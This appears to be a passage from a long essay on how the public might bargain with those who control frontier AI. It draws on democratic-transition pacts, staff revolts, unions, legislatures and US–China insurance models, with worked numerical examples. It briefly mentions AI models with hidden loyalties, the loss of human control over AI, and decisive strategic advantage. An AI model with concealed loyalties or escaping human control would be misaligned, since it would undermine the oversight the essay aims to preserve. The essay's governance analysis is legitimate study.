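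Sutskever signed too. He was still concerned about Altman's truthfulness, but he testified in 2026 that he believed the company would otherwise "be destroyed" (Hemmadi 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. In return, Altman accepted an investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024.

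The board had formal power, but it could not run an AI company without staff. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable because nearly all of them could move there together. The employees also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy their shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion.

The evidence is mixed on whether the directors were softliners and Altman a hardliner. The law firm WilmerHale, hired by a committee of the new board, found that the directors had acted within their discretion. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, they dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that former director Tasha McCauley testified that the board doubted what Altman told it. She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was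 overseeing the business effectively as the stakes for AI safety rose. In both accounts, the directors were trying to hold the chief executive accountable, and 97 percent of the staff sided with him.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee who testified for Elon Musk in the same trial, worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She also said OpenAI had later dissolved her team and a team that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. The 2025 settlement with the two attorneys general left the nonprofit with the right to remove the corporation's directors. The crisis suggests that this right gives the nonprofit little power if using it would make the staff leave.

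### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, employees of rival AI companies published a joint open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. The number had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

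The letter warns that AI could accelerate its own development beyond anyone's ability to control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down now. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

Przeworski's earlier paper helps explain why people might sign such a letter only in large numbers. In it, the benefit a member of the ruling bloc gets from joining a reform depends on how many others join. Suppose an employee values signing at 4, and signing alone would do 10 worth of harm to her career. If each hundred other names reduced the harm by 1, she would sign only if she expected at least 600 others. Publishing many names together, some of them famous, lets people pass that threshold at once, and anonymity reduces the harm for those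 who are still nervous.

The number of signatories is impressive for an industry of fierce rivals, but they are a small share of the workforce. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn staff numbers: 9.8 percent of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI division, Google DeepMind. Senior researchers were more likely to sign than others. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, the signatories did not threaten to leave.

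The staff who signed the letter had little reason to threaten their employers, because the employers agreed with them. The letter says competitive pressure stops each company and country from slowing down alone. In it, chief executives and staff jointly ask a government to limit their rivals as well as themselves, so it is a poor example of softliners challenging hardliners.

The signatories also disagree about who should decide the pace of progress. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes, not individual companies, should determine it, which would mean sharing power. Others said only that they wanted a plan in case a slowdown became necessary. A letter asking for an outside veto would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

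Some outsiders have asked for little more than the companies were already considering. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September called on frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The letter did not present this as a substitute for legislation. Verification would give outsiders information, but the companies would still write the terms among themselves.

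In September Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His chief scientist signed the letter, but the two men do not necessarily disagree, since it asks only for the ability to slow down later. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and could overrule him if they did.

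### Leaving and speaking out

Staff can also oppose their employers' decisions directly. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter to their own companies backing Anthropic's limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their warning that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Google still reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

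Others have resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares would have vested, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. Important colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A few weeks later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

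Two researchers who resigned in February had different complaints, neither of which was a demand for shared control. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic wrote about how hard it is to let values guide decisions, while Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

Resignations can help people outside the companies. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after Coxon's announcement, and attention grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown. The resignation may not have changed Anthropic's position, however. Amodei published his essay only days after Coxon left, but Anthropic had endorsed the July letter well before that.

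However, each resignation removes a possible negotiating partner from the company. Pay structures also discourage people from speaking out, whether they stay or leave. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the equity of departing employees who would not accept a non-disparagement clause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign.

### Divisions within the US government

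In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration restricted AI companies while opposing regulation. Nolan reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. The government applied these restrictions with few published rules. In September, Axios reported that Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

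Other parts of the executive followed conflicting policies. The FTC was investigating signatories of Trump's Accord, and the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic while other agencies could still use its products. Companies therefore have several officials to negotiate with, but no one who can clearly commit the whole government.

They also concern how tightly to control AI companies more than whether the executive should share its own power. An official who wants to block dangerous models may be just as keen to keep that decision away from Congress and the courts. He would be a softliner on AI development but not on sharing power, like a researcher who wants her company to slow down but keep control.

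Congress has a stronger interest in sharing control, because new laws would give it a say it now lacks. Its members disagree about how far to go. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that a moratorium on data centres was becoming a mainstream position among House Democrats. The FRONTIER Act, based on the Accord, is milder. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

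Hawley's investigation of OpenAI shows that some members of the president's party are willing to challenge AI companies, but not that many would take the harder step of challenging the president. If Trump vetoed an AI law, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him, so Democrats would need many Republican allies.

Przeworski's game suggests that the moratorium campaign could help or hinder a compromise. If moderate legislators joined it, reformers inside the companies might side with the hardliners, as they do in the table's left-hand column. But the game assumes that a united regime can always hold on. If the companies expected a moratorium to pass anyway, a milder law with some guarantees would look much better to them. A speaker in SSRC's *Democratization Revisited* makes the same point about dictators, who will negotiate if leaving with guarantees seems better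 than being overthrown.

### If AI does the research

The 2023 employee revolt at OpenAI worked because the company needed nearly everyone who threatened to leave. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models already lead about a quarter of the work of building their successors. As that share grows, threats to leave may be less effective.

Suppose a company and its researchers can produce 100 together. If the researchers leave, the company gets 5 and rivals pay the researchers 40. Staying together therefore creates a surplus of 55, and splitting it evenly gives the researchers 67.5. Now suppose AI does most of the research. The company can produce 70 alone, and its rivals, which also have capable AI, would pay the researchers only 10. Splitting the surplus evenly now gives the researchers only 20. AI reduces their leverage by making them easier to replace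 and less valuable to rivals.

To make up for this kind of weakness, Free Systems recommends giving employees formal rights. Engineers often notice a danger before directors or regulators do, but managers have the final say. The essay raises the idea of a "stop button" that would let any engineer pause a release until management shows it is safe. It cites the Challenger and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which managers overruled or ignored employees who saw problems. Formal rights would be much easier to win while companies still need their researchers.

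A few insiders could still have leverage after the rest had lost theirs. Without doing a large share of the research, someone with access to the company's systems could discover a hidden loyalty in a model, refuse to approve a training run, or give evidence to a journalist or a court. A small group of insiders might also be easier to organise than a large workforce.

But a company could choose a handful of people for their loyalty, pay them very well, watch them closely and replace anyone who refused an order. Their information would be valuable only if people outside the company could act on it in time.

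Insiders with formal powers are harder to sideline. In 2023, OpenAI's three independent directors could not have dismissed Altman without Sutskever's vote. The board reversed the dismissal because the staff and Microsoft backed Altman. If AI systems had been doing most of OpenAI's research, the staff's threat to quit would have been far weaker, and the board's decision might have stood.

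## Who could bargain for the public

On 31 August 1988 Poland's interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, met Lech Wałęsa and asked him to end that summer's strikes before any further talks. Wałęsa's union was still illegal, but within days he persuaded reluctant strikers to go back to work. In Ukraine, by contrast, three opposition leaders signed a deal for early elections with President Viktor Yanukovych on 21 February 2014, but the protesters they had signed for would not follow them. The crowd in central Kyiv booed the leaders that evening, and Yanukovych fled the city overnight.

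Iakovlev argues that an opposition can negotiate a pact only if it can make both a credible threat and a credible commitment. Unions can often do both, because strikes damage the economy and long-established organisations can hold their members to a deal. Unions took part in 16 of the 45 negotiations he studied. None of the 16 collapsed, and he reports that all led to democracy, compared with fewer than half of the rest. However, every union in his sample had already organised major strikes, so strong opposition may have produced both the pact and the democracy. Some countries, including Spain and South Africa, also managed without a union in the negotiations, although South Africa's largest union federation was allied with the African National Congress.

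### Why an unorganised public has nothing to trade

Iakovlev does not put a price on restraint, but a simple calculation can. Suppose unrest would cost a controller *L*. Its probability is *p₀* without a deal and *p₁* with one. The most he would give up for the deal is

*L* × (*p₀* − *p₁*)

A credible threat makes *p₀* high, and a credible commitment makes *p₁* low. The table uses *L* = 50.

| Who negotiates | Chance of unrest without a deal | Chance with a deal | Most the controller would give up |
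|---|---|---|---|
| A disciplined union | 0.9 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Leaders whom many protesters ignore | 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Nobody who speaks for the crowd | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A respected committee with no following | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If an outside veto would leave the controller 30 worse off, only the union could win a veto. An angry crowd might still frighten him into a policy concession, such as delaying a product. Millions of people could cancel their AI subscriptions in protest, but nobody could promise that they would come back.

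Five kinds of organisation might do better.

| Candidate | Mandate | What it can withhold | Can it deliver restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Elections | Legal permission, public money | Yes, until a later majority changes its mind |
| Trade union | Members' votes | Labour | Usually, while a contract runs |
| Data suppliers | Agreements with contributors | New or private information | Only if few suppliers stay outside |
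| Coalition of middle powers | Each government's own authority | Machines, components, markets | Yes, if its members stay together |
| Citizens' assembly | Random selection from the population | Nothing | No |

### Legislatures

A legislature has the best claim to speak for the public, and it can also restrain other authorities. AI companies dislike following different rules in each American state, and Congress could override state laws in return for a federal veto over dangerous releases. Congress nearly gave up this leverage in a budget bill that included a moratorium on state AI laws but did not require developers to accept any outside veto. Much of the industry supported the moratorium, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

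A later Congress can repeal what this one promises, but the government may have to pay damages if the promise was in a contract. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the United States liable to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that officials had agreed to let the banks use.

A legislature may also become less independent as AI makes some people much richer. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a vicious circle in which inequality gives the wealthy more political influence, which weakens democracy and makes it less able to reduce inequality. Their remedies include campaign finance reform and stronger unions, so they do not expect elections alone to protect the public.

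### Trade unions

The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has already traded restraint for limits on AI. Its members ratified a contract in June 2026 that requires producers who want to use a synthetic performer, an AI-generated actor that does not replicate a real one, to show that it brings "significant additional value". According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, the union can negotiate over each planned use, but the contract does not define "significant additional value".

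The studios wanted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one, for stability. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026), the union agreed only after the studios made the extra year worthwhile. A strike never seemed likely this time, as Associated Press' *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) notes, but the studios knew from the nearly four-month strike in 2023 what another would cost them.

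A much smaller union, with 60 members, won AI terms after a one-day walkout. TheWrap's *CBS News 24/7 Union Ratifies Contract With AI Guardrails* reports that the network must notify the union before introducing generative AI systems and bargain over the effects. Anyone the network lays off because of AI gets one and a half times the standard severance pay.

These contracts give workers information, money and a right to negotiate. But studios and broadcasters mostly use AI that other companies build, so neither contract limits what a frontier developer can train or release.

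Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to bargain directly with their employer. In 2018 a protest letter and resignations led Google to drop a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. A petition with about 600 signatures failed to stop a new Pentagon deal in 2026, and staff turned to unions, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*. They want an independent ethics body, a renewed promise not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools, and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that some are considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work that significantly improves products such as Gemini.

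Their mandate is still uncertain. Ninety-eight percent of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind supported the campaign, but a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise, and staff in general had not voted. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered mediated talks. On 12 November the unions applied to a government arbitration body to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED.

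Unions could easily lose recognition votes. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) describes a ballot at a video game company in which 93.2 percent of staff voted. A win for the union would have given staff consultation rights on AI and layoffs.

Even if the unions win at DeepMind, they might not be able to bargain over military work. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the company says staff can negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts to work on. British law largely supports the company, since an employer that must recognise a union has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. The staff's real leverage is that they are hard to replace. The organisers, whom Steinhorn quotes anonymously and with obvious sympathy, want to use that leverage before managers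 can claim that AI does the staff's jobs.

Governments can make it easier for workers to organise. A British right of access for unions came into force on 30 October 2026, and the union Prospect can now meet staff in Google's offices, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. But a union answers to its members, who might reasonably accept a large pay rise in exchange for dropping their demand for an ethics body, and the public would have no vote on that decision.

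### Organised suppliers of data

AI developers also need information that other people produce. A single journalist or researcher has almost no leverage over them, because anyone can copy information almost for free and competition pushes its price towards zero. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that producers pool their information under trusted intermediaries. The intermediaries would negotiate payment, reporting requirements and limits on how developers use the resulting AI, and would try to stop developers from taking the information without a deal.

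Competition authorities could treat such a pool as an illegal cartel. Vincent and his co-authors want regulators to exempt it, but they admit that collective action by workers could create an unhealthy "labor cartel". Even with an exemption, an archive outside the pool with much the same facts could undercut the pool.

Suppliers also cannot take back what a model has already learned, so their leverage depends on new material, such as tomorrow's news or unpublished medical records. Vincent and colleagues suggest also using private data to test AI systems on information the systems have never seen. That would help outsiders check a developer's claims even if the developer could train without the data.

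Courts can partly solve the problem of holdouts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A class settlement binds every member who does not opt out, so a few lawyers could promise to end the claims of a huge number of authors and publishers. The settlement paid them for past copying but gave them no say in how Anthropic trains its models.

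### Middle powers and citizens' assemblies

Middle powers are states that lack a leading AI developer but are rich or well placed enough to have influence. *AGI and liberal democracy*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what they might do to preserve liberal democracy. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and the European Union controls access to a large market. Their governments can deliver restraint more reliably than a protest movement because they issue the export licences and write the market rules.

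So far they have mostly used these powers for other purposes. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, largely at America's request. A coalition that wanted a veto over American developers would have to resist the same American pressure, and Washington could offer any member cheap access to AI in return for leaving. The coalition would also represent only its members' citizens, since a Dutch minister, for example, has no mandate from Nigerians. Some middle powers don't hold free elections either.

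A citizens' assembly can represent a population more closely than any of these, because organisers pick its members by lottery and give them time to hear evidence. But it cannot put pressure on anyone. An Irish assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in 2018 after parliament called a referendum. France's climate assembly made 149 proposals in 2020, and the government dropped or weakened many of them, even though President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter".

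An assembly could still decide what a stronger negotiator should ask for. In Tunisia in 2013, the main trade union federation joined with the employers' federation, a human rights league and the lawyers' association to mediate between the Islamist-led government and its opponents. The union could paralyse the country, and its partners made it harder to dismiss the talks as a labour dispute. A similar alliance over AI might combine an assembly's recommendations with the threat of a strike and a legislature willing to enact the result.

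### When the public's agent controls the AI

A government that voters rely on to bargain with AI's controllers might win control of AI itself and then need the public less. Suppose it would lose 50 from unrest today but only 5 once AI supplies its revenue and does most of its officials' work. The disciplined union in the first table could then get at most 4 from the government instead of 40.

Some power has already moved from companies to governments without reaching the public. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements with Google and other companies reportedly rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the companies have no right to "control or veto" the government's decisions about how to use their AI, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*.

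A legislature may be able to protect the public by authorising the executive's use of the most capable AI for only about a year at a time. The English Parliament usually authorised military discipline this way from 1689, so a king who stopped calling Parliament would have lost the legal power to punish mutineers. The time limit on AI use would work only if the people and AI systems running the programme actually stopped when the authority lapsed. It would also not prevent abuse that the legislature supported, so courts, unions and opposition parties would need their own rights to challenge such abuse.

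### The people who are not in the room

The objection that pacts serve the elites who negotiate them applies to all five candidates, because each leaves many people out. Those with the least leverage, such as people without jobs in countries without chip factories, are the least likely to be included in the negotiations, and a pact could make their position worse. Once a union or a group of states has secured a share of power, it has a reason to keep others out.

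Defenders reply that a narrow deal can be widened later. Poland held fully free parliamentary elections in October 1991, little more than two years after a deal that restricted competition. South Africa's negotiators agreed in 1993 on an interim constitution that guaranteed the larger parties a place in government until 1999, but they left the permanent one to an elected assembly, which adopted it in 1996. In both countries, however, people outside the talks could still strike and protest. If AI removes that pressure, the first deal must include a way to widen it.

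Requiring a broad electorate to ratify the deal would stop negotiators from trading away everyone else's interests in secret, but it is not enough alone. In 1957 about 95 percent of Colombian voters approved the pact that let two parties divide public offices between them until 1974. A yes-or-no vote gives people little choice if rejecting the deal means returning to violence, or to unchecked control by one company. Voters would have more influence if an assembly or legislature could amend the terms first.

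Open membership means that any group meeting published criteria can join without the existing members' consent. *Some problems in the study of the transition to democracy* makes the related point that democratic rules specify in advance who may take part and how conflicts end. Existing members have a financial reason to refuse newcomers. If three parties share a surplus of 60 equally, each gets 20. Adding a fourth party that raised the total to 72 would reduce each share to 18, so the original three would vote against it even though the four parties together would be better off.

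Review dates give excluded groups a known time to organise for, but the default if nobody agrees on new terms matters more. If the whole pact expires, a controller whose independence is growing can wait for it to end. The limits on the controller should therefore continue until all sides agree to replace them, while the guarantees it received should lapse unless a wider group votes to renew them. A controller would probably demand something extra for accepting such one-sided terms.

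## Bargaining while nobody knows who will be ahead

Uncertainty about future strength could lead to a pact even where outsiders have little leverage. A controller who no longer needs workers or voters may still fear that a rival will overtake him, and so prefer a guaranteed share of power to a gamble on having all of it or none. Such a pact resembles fire insurance, which can benefit both the homeowner and the insurer only if they agree to it before they know whether the house will burn down.

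### Courts as insurance for politicians

Politicians who write constitutions face a similar choice when they decide whether to create courts that can strike down their own laws. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, Ginsburg (2002) reasons that a party that might lose the next election gains a place to challenge the winner, while a party sure of winning has little use for such a court. Ginsburg therefore expects strong courts where nobody is sure of winning and weak ones where one party dominates.

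France fits this pattern. Charles de Gaulle was confident of staying in power when he introduced the 1958 constitution, which let only a few office-holders bring cases to the new Constitutional Council. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party governed in a coalition, extended this right to minority groups in parliament. His own party could then use it after losing power.

Ginsburg also compared constitutional courts in 18 post-communist countries. Where the largest party had a bigger lead in seats over the runner-up, courts tended to have fewer judges, shorter terms and less public access. Only the result for the number of judges was statistically significant on its own, though an index combining all three was too. The seat lead also doesn't capture a contrast Ginsburg draws between Bulgaria and Hungary, where it was nearly the same (17 and 18 percentage points). He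 attributes Bulgaria's restricted court to a Communist Party that remained intact, and Hungary's powerful one to a divided field of new parties.

In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, a broader study of 204 countries between 1781 and 2011, Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg found that domestic electoral politics drove the adoption of such courts. They found no general evidence that ideas or international norms did.

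Electoral rules are a more disputed example. In the standard account, divided right-wing parties adopted proportional representation to protect themselves from a rising left. Carles Boix's *Setting the rules of the game* similarly finds that ruling parties change the rules when new voters or new preferences alter the competition. But *Economic Interests and the Origins of Electoral Systems* (Cusack, Iversen and Soskice, 2007) rejects the standard account, finding that proportional representation strengthens the left and increases redistribution, which would make it poor insurance for the right.

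A party can also lose interest in insurance once it has won. Italy's Christian Democrats supported a constitutional court while helping to write the 1948 constitution. After they won the election, they delayed setting up the court, and it did not hear its first case until 1956.

Bargaining also doesn't always require uncertainty about who will be ahead. South Africa's National Party knew it would lose power under majority rule, but it bargained over the terms because it still controlled the state and the army.

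### A guaranteed share or a chance at everything

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies the insurance argument to AI. It supposes that the United States and China both expect one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both sides agree that the United States will win with probability *p* and China with 1 − *p*.

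Each side's utility, meaning how much it values an outcome, is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0, so the gamble is worth 4*p* to the United States and 4(1 − *p*) to China.

The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a side would value as much as the gamble. Its logarithm is 4*p* for the United States, so the amount is 10^(4*p*). For China, the amount is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). At even odds both amounts are 100, so each side would trade an even chance of 10,000 units for any guaranteed share above 100.

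The surplus is what remains after each side has received its certainty equivalent:

10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

A deal is possible unless one side is certain to win, but the terms become more lopsided as one side pulls ahead. Both would accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, but nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into a probability of winning.

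### What waiting costs

Forethought argues that the surplus should shrink, on average, over time. If both sides are rational, their estimate of the odds today already reflects everything they expect to learn, so it equals the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow. But the surplus falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance towards even.

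Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, which makes the surplus 8,409. Within a year, news will change its chance to 65 or 95 percent, with equal probability. The surplus will then be 9,577 or 3,689, an average of 6,633.

The leader may still prefer to wait. If the two sides always divide the surplus evenly, signing now gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. Waiting gives the United States either 5,187 or 8,154, which it values as much as a guaranteed 6,503. China gets either 4,814 or 1,846, which it values as much as a guaranteed 2,981.

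China could answer this with a side payment, as Forethought suggests. In this example, any extra payment between 714 and 1,230 units would make both sides better off than waiting.

The two sides together would value signing now only about 516 more than waiting, even though the expected surplus would drop by 1,776 if they waited. Most of that drop comes from the leader's better prospects without a deal, and there would still be 10,000 units to divide next year. The benefit of signing early would be far larger if one side might win outright before then, because a winner would no longer have a selfish reason to share.

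### Controllers who do not mind risk

All these gains come from risk aversion. The next table repeats the calculation for two other attitudes to risk. With square-root utility, the value of extra resources falls more slowly than with logarithmic utility. With linear utility, every unit is worth the same, so the controller is risk-neutral.

| Utility | Surplus at *p* = 0.5 | Surplus at *p* = 0.9 | Surplus at *p* = 0.99 |
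|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 9,800 | 6,016 | 879 |
| Square root | 4,900 | 1,763 | 193 |
| Linear | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The surplus is −1 rather than zero in the last row because the loser's single unit exists only if there is no deal.

A controller who mainly wants personal comfort should be very averse to risk, since a second fortune would add little to their comfort. But someone who wants to spread a moral view or settle other planets might achieve twice as much with twice the resources. Forethought accepts that people with such impartial aims may value resources more linearly. The founders of AI companies have also chosen riskier careers than most people would.

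If only one side is averse to risk, a deal is still possible but favours the other side. At even odds of winning, a risk-neutral controller needs about 5,000 units to accept a deal, while a rival with logarithmic utility needs only 100. If they split the rest evenly, the risk-neutral controller gets 7,450 and the rival gets 2,550.

Losing also has to be bad enough to insure against. The founders of a defeated company would probably still be rich and protected by the courts. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, each side would need 3,162 units to accept a deal at even odds, and the surplus under logarithmic utility would fall from 9,800 to 3,675. The insurance argument is therefore stronger for states that could lose their independence than for companies that could lose their market.

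Risk-neutral controllers might still want a deal that prevented damage. Ginsburg points out that politicians can want a constitutional court without being risk-averse. A party with a one-in-four chance of governing will probably be in opposition, so it benefits from rules that protect the opposition. Suppose an unrestrained AI race had a 10 percent chance of leaving both sides with nothing. Two risk-neutral rivals could then expect about 9,001 units between them, and a deal that removed the danger would produce a surplus of 999.

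Sharing the gains might make a race safer. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals have no incentive to deploy AI prematurely if they will share the prize equally. But two sides may both prefer restraint and still fail to achieve it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two countries that would both rather pause than race, but each fears that the other would race to victory while it paused.

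Fear of defeat can also make people take more risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. An official who saw an equal share as defeat would not sign Forethought's deal, however much he feared losing.

### Overconfidence and secret progress

Rivals may disagree about the odds. If each side privately believes it has a 90 percent chance of winning, each needs 3,981 units to accept a deal. That totals 7,962 of the 10,000 units available, so a deal is still possible. At 95 percent, each needs 6,310, and no division can satisfy both. With square-root utility, a deal becomes impossible once both sides put their chances above about 70 percent. With linear utility, any overconfidence prevents one.

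Some mistakes about a rival's progress make a deal easier. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress. An American government that overrated China would settle for less than it could have demanded.

Waiting can also help when overconfidence prevents a deal. Two sides that each claimed a 95 percent chance might learn from another year of competition that the odds were 60 to 40, which would create a surplus of 9,709. Forethought's case for signing as early as possible therefore applies to rivals who already agree on the odds.

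Secret progress is harder to deal with. Suppose China thinks the odds are even, but knows that a secret American project has either succeeded, raising the US chance to 95 percent, or failed, lowering it to 5 percent. If the project succeeded, the United States will refuse an even split because it needs at least 6,310 units. If the project failed, the United States will accept. China would therefore conclude from an American acceptance that China was far ahead, and would demand at least 6,310 units. The even split fails in both cases, although the two sides could reach some deal if both knew the result. Health insurers have a similar problem, because people who know they are ill are the most eager to buy a policy.

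The side that seems to be behind may have secrets too. Players stole AI models or research secrets in all the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Their rivals often found out only near the end, when the theft threatened to cancel out everything they had achieved.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that may slow down voluntarily because getting too far ahead of safety research could end both firms' profits. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities before deploying them. The longer it can hide them, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to abandon restraint.

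But complete openness could destroy the gains from insurance, because if both sides could see exactly who was going to win, the leader would have nothing to insure against. *Relational Communication* (2019) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with pointing out in 1971 that more public information can leave people worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) similarly reports that, in its model and an earlier one, AI races are safest when developers know nothing about anyone's capabilities, and public information is often more dangerous than private information.

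An ideal inspection would confirm that neither side had a hidden lead without revealing who was more likely to win. That may be impossible, because an inspector would use much the same evidence to answer both questions.

### Who gets insured

Forethought argues that a division between two great powers would be better than total victory for one, partly because people could compare the two systems and perhaps move between them. But neither government would have to give its own citizens a say. The public has almost no chance of winning the race, so a controller gains nothing by offering to share the risk with it.

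The public might benefit if controllers protected themselves against losing by supporting rules that apply to everyone. A court that any citizen can use also protects politicians who have lost an election. Executives who feared a rival's victory might likewise support independent courts and strict limits on whoever won. Brockman and Sutskever had the same kind of reason in 2017 to object to a structure that could have made Musk a dictator.

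A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of its paper, would prefer the United States and China to jointly build one superintelligent system and align it with "the good". The two countries would then share decisions rather than divide resources, but their negotiators would be choosing values for everyone else as well as for themselves.

### Signing before anyone understands the terms

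Rivals gain most from insurance when they know least about the future, but that is also when they are most likely to misjudge what they are signing away. Forethought considers this the main objection to early deals. Its example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People worried about losing their jobs to AI might sell a claim on its future profits just as cheaply.

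Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal before letting them sign it, and allowing an arbiter to cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what the parties could have known. But a side that lost through bad luck would have a strong incentive to claim the deal had been unwise, and Forethought leaves open who would decide.

The parties could also make a shorter deal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. An AI deal might likewise cover only resources that people could use within 20 years. But an expiry date would again favour whichever side was growing stronger, and both might race to become that side.

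A cap on how much anyone can trade away would limit the damage from a bad bargain without requiring a new negotiation. Forethought suggests a cap of, say, 10 percent of each party's eventual claim on future resources. Between the two powers, the winner might then keep 9,000 units and give the loser 1,000. With logarithmic utility and even odds, this promise would raise the value of the gamble from 100 units to about 3,000, compared with 5,000 for an even split. A small guarantee could therefore provide much of the insurance while leaving most questions for later. But the loser would have to trust a rival with about nine times its resources not to take the guaranteed share back.

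## Decisive strategic advantage and the enforcement of promises

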